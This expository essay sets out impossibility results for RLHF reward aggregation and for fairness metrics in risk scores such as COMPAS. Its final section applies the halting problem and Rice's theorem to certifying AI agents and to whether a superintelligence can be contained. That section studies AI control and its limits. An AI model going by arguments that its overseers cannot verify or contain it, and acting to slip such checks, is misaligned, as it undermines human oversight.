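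Mishra's stronger conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", rests on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that any rule that always gives at least two people the final say over a private choice between two options must, for some combinations of preferences, override a preference that everyone shares. Mishra's example, in which two raters disagree about whether a chatbot should call a political party fascist, doesn't produce this conflict. The answer that the party is not fascist respects both of the private choices Mishra describes, and it is one rater's favourite, so the two raters cannot both prefer something else. In Sen's example, the conflict arises because people have preferences about what others read. A chatbot that answers each user differently avoids this conflict only if users don't mind what it tells everyone else.

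Mishra advises developers to disclose how they combine raters' judgements. This advice is sound without either theorem, because different rules for combining the same comparisons can produce different models.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that developers who use human feedback are already making collective choices, and that voting theory can help them decide how to combine conflicting input. On this view, Arrow's theorem is a reason to choose a rule deliberately. Most later work takes this approach and examines which requirements RLHF meets and under what conditions.

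### When one score per response is enough

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, shows when scores can represent majority preferences. Scores do this if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. Assuming no majority vote is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. This result covers any reward model that gives each response one number, not just those that use the Bradley–Terry formula, because only the order of the scores matters.

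If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can match those preferences, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences put all the responses in a single order, and any descending list of numbers assigned in that order can serve as scores.

The theorem is about whether suitable scores exist, not whether training will find them. In the example with five raters, there is no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry scores still put the wrong response first. A cycle also doesn't always matter. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them. No reward model can get all the majorities right in this case, but one could still score the fourth response highest, which may be all that a developer who wants good answers needs.

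### Why cycles become nearly certain in theory

In the other half of the paper, Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models are "fundamentally incapable of fully capturing human preferences".

The proof assumes that rankings follow the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on down the ranking. Raters rank the responses independently of one another. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. This is the "impartial culture" assumption that led election theorists to expect far too many cycles. Unequal weights are more realistic, but the proof requires them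 to stay within fixed limits regardless of the number of responses.

The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. If each group has at least a probability p of forming a cycle, the probability that none of them does is at most (1 − p) multiplied by itself once for each group, which shrinks towards zero. With three raters and equally likely rankings, there are 6³ = 216 ways to rank a group, and 12 of them are cycles, so p is 1/18. A simple calculation then shows how many responses guarantee a cycle with even odds:

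| Raters | Largest weight ÷ smallest | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (all rankings equally likely) | 39 |
| 4 | 1 | 6,388 |
| 3 | 2 | 28,746 |
| 5 | 2 | about 16.6 million |

The figure for four raters is so high because three responses cannot form a cycle when a majority is three of the four raters. The proof instead uses groups of four responses and counts only one kind of cycle, so each group multiplies the bound by only 2303/2304.

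If raters' rankings really were random, cycles would be common in ordinary training data, even though nobody collects 6,388 responses to a prompt. The proof gives only lower bounds on how often cycles occur, and the true frequencies are much higher. For example, 39 responses contain 9,139 different groups of three, and the proof uses only 13 of them. With three raters and equally likely rankings, about 508 of the 9,139 groups would be cycles on average. Even nine responses contain 84 groups of three, of which between four and five would be cycles on average.

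The better objection is to the model of preferences. In the Luce model, all raters draw their preferences from the same distribution, so they disagree only by chance and don't form camps with opposing values. If one response has twice the weight of another, each rater prefers it with probability 2/3. A majority of three raters then prefers it 74% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters more than 99.9% of the time. A large enough panel will therefore almost certainly rank a fixed set of responses with different weights in order of weight, without any cycle. Cycles arise in the theorem because the panel stays fixed while the number of responses grows, so that more and more of them are nearly tied.

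Most of these cycles therefore arise by chance from the choice of raters, and are little evidence of conflicts in the public. Real populations do contain camps with different preferences, which could produce cycles that no number of raters would remove. But the Luce model leaves out such camps, so it can't be used to estimate how often they cause cycles. Putting responses in the wrong order also does the least harm when their weights are nearly equal, much as Tullock said of options near the centre of opinion.

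Liu and colleagues recommend an alternative without scores, called Nash learning from human feedback. A model learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and two copies of the language model then compete to produce the preferred one. If some response beats all the others, both copies learn to give it every time. If none does, each copy does best by varying its answers. In a symmetrical cycle of three responses, each copy would give each response a third of the time.

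Liu and colleagues present this variety as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people preferred one response to every alternative, the model would give only that response. Their analysis also omits the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. In practice, that penalty keeps some variety under either method.

### One rater for each comparison

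The same five researchers wrote the main defence of RLHF against this kind of criticism. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, because a second would double the cost. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair, though different people may label different pairs. A response's share of wins against any rival is then either 0 or 1, so its Borda count is the number of rivals it beats. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it gets the highest score. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

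This fixes the example with five raters, but each "majority" in the theorem is now a single person. Suppose that 60% of the public prefer one response to each of its three rivals, and that a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair. The public's favourite wins all three comparisons with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. With eight rivals, the probability is below 2%. If one response does win all its comparisons in the labels, training will preserve it as the winner, but it may not be the public's favourite. If one rater instead ranks the whole set, there can be no cycle, and the winner is that rater's favourite.

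The disagreement between raters also remains. A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to many prompts, and one rater's labels affect how it scores responses to similar prompts that someone else labelled. Raters' conflicting preferences can therefore still influence the same scores, even if each pair of responses is labelled only once.

When several people do label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest training on the majority vote as a single label. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. If the raters have consistent rankings, the rule always puts a Condorcet winner first and respects unanimous preferences. It violates Arrow's independence condition, since adding or removing a third response can change which of two others has more wins, but giving up that condition seems reasonable for a reward model.

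The defence of majority labels doesn't address the information they lose. A vote of 51 to 49 produces the same label as a vote of 100 to 0. Xiao and colleagues themselves argue that always giving the majority's answer can be unfair to everyone else. They suggest that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a model might give it 60% of the time and the other 40%. Ordinary RLHF can reproduce such proportions when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preferences exactly, but it fails a further requirement they propose for fairness between subgroups when the formula doesn't fit. Ranking a Condorcet winner first therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model treats different groups well.

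### Overruling a unanimous preference

These results assume that training can give each response whatever score fits best. Real reward models compute scores from features of the response, so they cannot adjust each score separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) studies the simplest such case, using a model called linear social choice. Each response is a point in a space of features, and each voter has a direction in that space and prefers responses that lie further along it. The reward model must also use a single direction. Ge and colleagues found that the best-fitting direction can rank response B above response A even when every voter prefers A.

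Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen using an example with only one voter. For instance, suppose each response has two features, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−0.1, 0.1). The voter gives half a point for each unit of the first feature and one point for each unit of the second. A is then worth 0.5, C 0.05 and B 0, so the voter ranks them A, C, B.

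Now suppose the reward model's direction must have length 1, which limits how far apart the scores can be. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which lies far from the others along the first feature. The best fit therefore points only about three degrees away from that feature. C then scores about −0.09 and B scores zero, so the reward model ranks B above C, although the only voter prefers C. With several voters, no explicit limit is necessary, because their disagreements penalize large score differences and restrict the reward model in much the same way.

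A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They also prove that it cannot occur with linear reward models if, among other assumptions, the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and the responses in each pair are equally far apart. Real datasets won't look like this, but developers control which comparisons they collect. Ge and colleagues found a voting rule that satisfies unanimity in the linear model, so this failure comes from the training method, not from a conflict between Arrow's conditions.

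Unanimity is rare among thousands of raters, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide the comparisons. A response could then be less helpful and more harmful than another and still get the higher score. Their constructions prove that this is possible, but don't show how often it happens.

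### How much combining preferences can cost

A reward model can serve people badly even when there are only two responses, where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply and Condorcet cycles can't occur. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. If all raters choose the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, because the comparisons don't record how strongly each rater prefers one response to the other. But A gives users an average value of 0.06, while B would give them 0.40.

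Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define an alignment method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value under the trained model. They assume each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with values between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number β that measures how reliably people choose what they value more.

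Some unreliability in people's choices is useful, because people choose less consistently when they care less. With β = 10, the 60% in the example would choose A only 73% of the time. A would win 44% of all comparisons, so the reward model would correctly score B higher.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, for large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β, even with no limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. Nash learning achieves about β/2, the best any method can guarantee. When there is a limit, as there normally is, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β or even be unbounded, depending on which pairs the raters see. These results are a stronger argument for changing the method than the near-certainty of cycles, because they concern users' welfare and allow for lasting differences in values. However, they describe the worst case and do not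 measure how much value any deployed model loses.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. The first arises because the model's features make different responses look alike, and the second because no set of scores can fit the preferences among the responses the features do distinguish. More detailed features reduce the first part, but they can increase the second by exposing conflicts that coarser features had averaged out.

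In the example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, both must get the same score, and the model wrongly predicts an even split between them. If the features distinguish all three, the model can score each one separately, but no set of scores fits the cycle, and the best fit gives all three the same score. The total error is the same in both cases, but the explanation for it is different.

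Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and people's judgements of chatbot responses. As the features became more detailed, the first kind of error fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that more detailed features can make a reward model worse. This inference is doubtful, because a model with more detailed features can always reproduce the coarser model's scores without using the extra detail, so its best possible fit to the same preferences cannot be worse. The higher total more likely comes from how they fitted or restricted the scores. Their results do suggest that a single score fits real preferences imperfectly, but the error they measure is not a count of cycles, since it also includes consistent preferences that depart from the Bradley–Terry formula.

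As evidence that real preferences can be cyclic, Liu and colleagues cite the Danish poll about prime ministers, not data from raters. A count like Barbaro and Kurella's, but of raters' preferences, would be far more informative. Ordinary training data can't easily provide one, because one label per pair doesn't show which response a majority prefers. Several people would have to compare the same set of responses.

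### Ratings that may not express preferences

Even that would not be enough if the labels don't reflect stable opinions. Liu and colleagues assume that each rater has a definite ranking of all the responses. Xiao and colleagues drop this assumption but still treat each label as a preference that training should preserve. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings are not preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

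They searched two datasets with 100-point scales for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or similar material. In PRISM, which records people's ratings of chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 did. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

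Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt and response were identical. They judged that 25 of them, or 57%, expressed no real preference. That percentage applies only to these cases, which were selected for being inconsistent, and not to ratings in general. Most repeated ratings in both datasets were within 15 points of each other. In PluriHarms, where they compared only seven pairs of prompts, 71% of ratings were this close when the two prompts meant the same thing, and 17% differed by more than 30 points.

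These errors may not cancel out over many raters, as random errors largely would. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The results also don't show whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

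Unstable ratings weaken both the critics' case and the defenders'. If raters compare three responses in pairs, with one label per pair, and answer at random, the labels will form a cycle a quarter of the time, even though the raters have no preferences that could conflict. The rest of the time, one response beats the other two, and the reward model will rank it first. A study of how often raters' preferences form cycles would therefore need to ask the same people the same questions twice, to separate real disagreement from noise.

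## Auditing risk scores for fairness between groups

The theorems about fairness between groups apply when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, and auditors of risk scores can usually measure whether it is. It is harder to know how much the voting theorems limit RLHF, because nobody has yet counted how often raters' preferences form cycles.

### The COMPAS dispute

US courts use a program called COMPAS to score defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. Northpointe, which developed the program, replied that COMPAS's predictions were as reliable for black defendants as for white ones.

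Both sides had their numbers right, but they had measured different things. Suppose everyone with a score above some cutoff counts as high-risk. An auditor can then calculate three rates for each group:

- *False positive rate (FPR):* of the people who did not reoffend, the share with a high-risk label.
- *False negative rate (FNR):* of the people who did reoffend, the share with a low-risk label.
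- *Positive predictive value (PPV):* of the people with a high-risk label, the share who reoffended.

Auditors also check calibration. A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score reoffend equally often, whichever group they belong to. A stricter version requires the score to equal the probability of reoffending, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.

ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants using ProPublica's cutoff, a score above 4. The results imply a false positive rate of about 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones. Northpointe compared positive predictive value, which was roughly equal for the two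 groups (59% for white defendants), and other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS was calibrated.

Each of these is worth caring about. A defendant who is not going to reoffend benefits from a low false positive rate, while a judge needs "high-risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant.

### Why the rates cannot all match

The base rate p is the share of a group who reoffend. Chouldechova showed that if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

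To see why, take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and (1−FNR)pN of them have a high-risk label. These are the true positives. The other (1−p)N people do not reoffend, and FPR(1−p)N of them have a high-risk label anyway. These are the false positives. Out of everyone with the label, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1−PPV are false positives, so

> FPR(1−p) / ((1−FNR)p) = (1−PPV) / PPV,

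which rearranges to

> FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR).

This is just bookkeeping, so it holds for any method of labelling people, including a judge's intuition. Suppose that PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in every group. The last two factors then multiply to 0.3, and the base rate determines the FPR:

| Base rate | p/(1−p) | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 30% |
| 45% | 0.82 | about 25% |
| 30% | 0.43 | about 13% |

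If the base rates are 50% and 30%, people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in the first group as in the second. If the base rates are 50% and 45%, the difference in likelihood is only about five percentage points.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. With equal PPV and equal FNR, the FPR for black defendants would have to be 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also had a lower FNR for black defendants, meaning it missed a smaller share of those who reoffended. The identity therefore makes some imbalance in error rates unavoidable at equal PPV, but not one as large as ProPublica found.

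A developer can choose which rate to let differ between groups. Chouldechova calculates that keeping PPV equal and lowering the FPR for black defendants to the white level would miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. Alternatively, the developer could use a separate cutoff for each group to give black defendants the same FPR and FNR as white defendants, and let PPV differ. A high-risk label would then mean a 70% chance of reoffending for a black defendant and 59% for a white one. Chouldechova thinks this may be better in at least some cases.

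Equal error rates don't necessarily make anyone better off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the cutoff for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to the other group's 26.9%. This closes the gap by falsely labeling more people in one group as high-risk, without removing any false labels from the other.

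### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem without using a cutoff. They treat the score as a probability and set three requirements:

- *Calibration within groups.* In each group, a share s of the people with score s have the predicted outcome.
- *Balance for the positive class.* People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
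- *Balance for the negative class.* People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

No method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts every case perfectly.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who don't. The two balance requirements make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

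> (1−p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1−p) · (1−y).

If the two groups have different values of p, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when y is 1 and x is 0. This means everyone who has the outcome gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

When base rates are equal, a score can easily meet all three requirements by giving everyone the same number, but such a score is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also ask how accurate a fair score can be in this case.

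The theorem applies very widely, because it lets the method use any information, including the person's group, and make random choices. The only real question about its assumptions is what the base rates measure. ProPublica's data record people whom the police caught, and Chouldechova notes that US police forces solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI's statistics. If two groups reoffended equally often but the police caught more people from one of them, the recorded base rates would differ. The theorem would still apply to predictions of the recorded outcome, but the conflict would come from policing, not from a difference in behaviour.

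An auditor can't avoid this problem by editing the data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study of hiring in which researchers resampled the data to make the base rates equal. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they checked against data from audit studies.

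### A few points of tolerance

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners are usually content if the rates are close rather than exactly equal, and that the impossibility then largely disappears. They suggest that in many settings a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in the false positive rate might be acceptable.

The first step was to find which combinations of rates are arithmetically possible. For every pair of base rates, a program listed the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV, in whole percentage points, that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups and differ between the groups by no more than a set tolerance. Raising the tolerance from zero to ten points increased the number of combinations from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were possible as long as the base rates were less than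 about 20 points apart.

This is a count of possibilities, like the count of all files or all rankings, and real scores needn't be spread evenly over them. Bell and colleagues also give a formula for the share of combinations that pass, but it replaces the PPV requirement with one on overall accuracy, which is much easier to meet. Any score whose FPR equals its FNR has the same accuracy in both groups, whatever the base rates, so the formula doesn't relax a comparable impossibility.

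Their experiments used real data from five sources: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese secondary schools, a Taiwanese lender, a diabetes hospital in Bangladesh and the American Community Survey. These gave 32 comparisons, each pairing a predicted outcome with a characteristic such as sex, race or living in a rural area. For each comparison, an optimizer searched for lists of people of different lengths, with 30% of the people on each list wrongly included, so that FPR, FNR and PPV were all close between groups. It succeeded at every length in 15 comparisons, at some lengths in 14, and at none in three.

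These results are encouraging but weaker than they look, because the optimizer was given the true outcomes and could use them to choose exactly which people to misclassify. The results therefore show that a fair list exists, but a real model has to produce one before anyone knows who will default or fall ill. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is an open problem.

Bell and colleagues also defined "close" differently in their experiments. They required the ratio of the groups' rates to be between 0.8 and 1.2, because allowing a difference of a few points is too lenient when the rates are tiny. But for PPV, the ratio is the more lenient test, since a PPV of 70% in one group and 56% in another would pass.

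Short lists make the task easier still, because they leave out nearly everyone with the outcome. The FNR is then close to 100% in every group and automatically meets the fairness criterion. In the diabetes data, the most extreme case, the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, yet the optimizer succeeded when the list held between 5% and 10% of the patients. Such a list misses about nine in ten of the people it is supposed to identify. This may be reasonable for a programme that can help only a few people, and Bell and colleagues are right that such limits are common in public policy, but a screening test that missed so many people would be hard to defend.

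By Chouldechova's identity, the difficulty of passing depends on the ratio between the groups' values of p/(1−p), where p is the base rate, so the base-rate gap in percentage points is not a reliable guide. For the Ukrainian-language exam, the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, and no list passed. For income in the American data, they were 36% for women and 47% for men, and lists of every length passed. The ratio is 2.7 for the exam and 1.6 for income. For COMPAS it is also about 1.6, so COMPAS might well pass a test like this one.

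We can check this with the Broward County figures. White defendants had an FPR of 23%, an FNR of 47% and a PPV of 59%. If those rates stayed the same and black defendants had an FPR of 28% and an FNR of 52%, the PPV for black defendants would be 64%, and each of the three rates would differ between the groups by about five points. A tolerance of five points is roughly enough to make the three rates compatible, but we can't tell from this whether any score could achieve them.

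But consider the people with a low-risk label in this example. About 43% of the black defendants among them would reoffend, compared with 28% of the white ones. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on race. PPV covers only the high-risk label, whereas calibration covers every score, so passing Chouldechova's three tests approximately does not mean passing Kleinberg and colleagues' tests approximately. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a general version of this point: if two groups' data differ and can take infinitely many values, no finite list of fairness tests can rule out a violation of some other test. (Whether the undetected difference matters depends on the decision, as they point out.)

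### Public policy and the case for contradiction

Bell and colleagues also cite *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), by Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani. In four public policy problems, Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted models so that each one missed people in need about equally often in every group. They found that this hardly reduced the models' overall PPV.

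This is good news for anyone who runs such a programme, and it is better evidence than results from an optimizer with access to the answers, because the models had to make real predictions. However, Rodolfa and colleagues tested a different tradeoff from the one in the impossibility theorems. They equalized one error rate, which the theorems never ruled out, and measured the loss in overall precision. They did not measure whether PPV was also equal between groups.

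Dai and Xiao (2025) offer a more philosophical defence in *Embracing Contradiction*. They argue that conflicts between fairness measures are useful and need not impede responsible AI. People disagree about what fairness is, and keeping several measures ensures that each view is represented. No single measure captures the whole concept. They add that training a model on conflicting objectives can stop it from exploiting the quirks of any one of them.

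The argument for keeping several measures is persuasive for reporting, but it doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. A court still has to choose a cutoff, and any cutoff will favour some measures over others. The claim about training is more speculative. One of Dai and Xiao's examples is a vision model that improved when it learned two tasks at once, which is quite different from a risk score that has to satisfy two definitions of fairness. Their evidence that conflicting fairness measures can nearly agree in practice comes largely from Bell and colleagues, whom they mistakenly credit with using 18 datasets instead of five. They conclude that researchers should work out how much inconsistency is acceptable, so their position also depends on that amount.

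### How much tolerance is needed

Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated the objection about exactness. They proved that if a score meets their three requirements to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or the score is nearly perfect, in the sense that people who have the outcome get an average score of at least 1 − f(ε). Here

> f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

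As ε shrinks to zero, so does f(ε), and we recover the exact theorem. The impossibility therefore doesn't vanish as soon as we allow the slightest error. But f(ε) is large for the tolerances that practitioners have in mind. At a tolerance of 5%, it is about 0.32, so the theorem rules out nothing unless the base rates are more than 32 points apart. They are closer than that in COMPAS and in 31 of Bell and colleagues' 32 comparisons. At a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.1, and the theorem applies to a gap like the one in Broward County.

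Matsui Smola and Smola prove a more useful bound. Define a score's average error as the average distance between the score and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.5 for everyone has an average error of 0.5, and a perfect score has an average error of zero. Then, in each group,

> base-rate gap × average error ≤ calibration mismatch + score gap.

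The score gap is a weighted average of two differences between the groups, one in the average score of people who have the outcome and one in the average score of people who don't. The calibration mismatch is the difference between the groups in how far the average score is from the base rate. If the score is calibrated, the mismatch is zero, and the tolerance for the score gap must be at least the base-rate gap times the average error. If each group's average score may also differ from its base rate by up to the same tolerance, the mismatch can be up to twice the tolerance, and the minimum tolerance is a third as large.

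With an average error of 0.4, which is plausible for a score like COMPAS, the minimum tolerances are as follows:

| Base rates | Minimum if calibrated | Minimum if calibration is also approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 51% and 39% (COMPAS) | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% and 30% | 8.0 points | 2.7 points |

These are lower bounds, so auditors may need a larger tolerance in practice. Even so, they explain much of the disagreement. An auditor who accepts differences of five points should have little trouble with a base-rate gap of five points. With a gap of 20 points, the same auditor has to give up calibration or accept a larger difference in scores. COMPAS is a borderline case, which may be partly why people have argued about it for so long.

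The two camps therefore agree on the mathematics. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not analysing which definitions are violated in particular datasets. Bell and colleagues accept the exact theorem but consider base-rate gaps of 10 to 15 points common and a tolerance of five points reasonable in many contexts. The remaining dispute is about which gaps and tolerances are usual, and the answer depends on the datasets chosen. The gap was under ten points in 24 of Bell and colleagues' 32 comparisons and under five in 15, which helps explain why their success rate was so high. The three datasets in *The Pokémon Theorem* have gaps of 8.6, 13.2 and 19.9 points (the 13.2 is COMPAS, with slightly different filters).

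The right size for a tolerance is also a moral question. About 1,800 of the black defendants in Chouldechova's data did not reoffend, so five percentage points of FPR is about 90 people falsely labeled high-risk.

### Choosing a measure and a tolerance

The main lesson for auditors is that calling a score fair is incomplete without naming the measure of fairness. This lesson has had some effect on how researchers evaluate systems. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites Chouldechova's theorem and warns that a study with only one measure can hide the tradeoff that practitioners most need to see. It therefore reports differences in both selection rates and error rates for each of its eight domains. This is evidence about research, and courts or lenders may be slower to change.

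Auditors often take their fairness measure from a rule instead of choosing it by analyzing the case. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) reports that many legal and professional frameworks use statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates. One advantage is that an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's true outcome. But when base rates differ, equal selection rates can conflict with equal error rates, and Bargh recommends comparing the base rates before relying on statistical parity. Wherever outcome data exist, auditors can easily make this comparison and learn in advance whether the theorems are likely to matter.

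Some auditors now fix a tolerance as well. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a difference between groups exceeds a preset tolerance, allowing for chance variation in the sample. For COMPAS, it finds with 90% confidence that the difference in PPV is at least 2.51 points. Northpointe's claim of equal predictive value therefore fails if the tolerance is two points. If the tolerance is three points, the audit doesn't prove a violation, but it doesn't prove that the difference is below three points either. Since one point can change the verdict, the auditor should have to name the tolerance before seeing the data.

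## Certifying a program or an AI agent before it runs

People who let software act on their machines or their money often want a guarantee, before a program starts, that it will never do a particular thing. This is a stricter standard than an auditor applies when accepting a risk score whose errors differ by a point or two between groups. The guarantee matters more when an AI agent writes the program, because the program may run before anyone has read it. Two theorems, one from 1936 and one from 1953, limit what a checker can guarantee.

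### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such an algorithm, D, existed, we could write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses D to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. G then loops forever if D predicts that the program would stop, and stops if D predicts that it would run forever. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G.

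A yes-or-no question like this one is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Many questions about safety inherit the problem. Suppose a company claims to have a checker that reads any program and correctly reports whether it will ever open a certain safe. We could use the checker to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
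2. Write a new program P: "Run M on w, without letting it affect anything outside. If it stops, open the safe."
3. P opens the safe exactly if M stops on w.
4. Give P to the checker. Its verdict on P tells us whether M stops.

These steps work for every M and w, so the checker cannot exist. P amounts to "solve this puzzle, then do the forbidden thing", and the argument holds even if nobody runs P.

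In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program does and some programs have it while others don't. The proof uses a program that runs forever and never does anything visible. If this silent program has the property, let Q be a program that lacks it. Then the program "run M on w, then behave like Q" lacks the property exactly if program M stops on input w, so an algorithm that decided the property would also decide whether M stops, which no algorithm can do in general. (If the silent program lacks the property, choose a Q that has it.) Rice's theorem therefore covers "never leaks customers' data" and "never opens the safe", but not questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction for opening the safe.

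Rice's theorem means that for every checker, there is a program on which it gives a wrong answer or no answer. No single program makes every checker fail, because every program is either safe or unsafe, so a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right about it. The difficulty is knowing which of the two is right. Tomás Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* describes a short program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Testing it up to two million finds no problem but doesn't prove that it is safe, whereas a proof of the conjecture would.

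### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this reduction to AI, with harming humans as the forbidden act. They conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm humans. To extend this result to AI, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They reject restricting the machine to simpler programs that people can verify, arguing that problems like epidemics and climate change are too complicated for such programs.

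The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the following month. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers need to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the assumption about simulation. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program too, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and an AI could be designed not to run arbitrary subroutines.

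CSER is right that being able to run any program is different from running every program. Ordinary laptops can run any program, within the limits of their memory. But the suggestion that AI could avoid arbitrary subroutines is now hard to defend, since agents routinely run code that they or their users have just written. A better reply is that the harm such code can do depends on what the operator lets it access. Roman Yampolskiy doubts that people can control advanced AI at all, but even his *On Controllability of AI* (2020) observes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

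The paper also uses "contained" in an unusual sense. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks the machine whenever in doubt would fail this definition, although most people would say that the machine was contained. The theorem rules out a strategy that perfectly separates harmful from harmless behavior. The practical question is how much useful work an overcautious strategy would prevent, and computability theory doesn't settle it.

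Alfonseca and colleagues concede some of this. They note that people use smartphones without any proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war, and that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though not zero. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might be like rather than on the halting problem.

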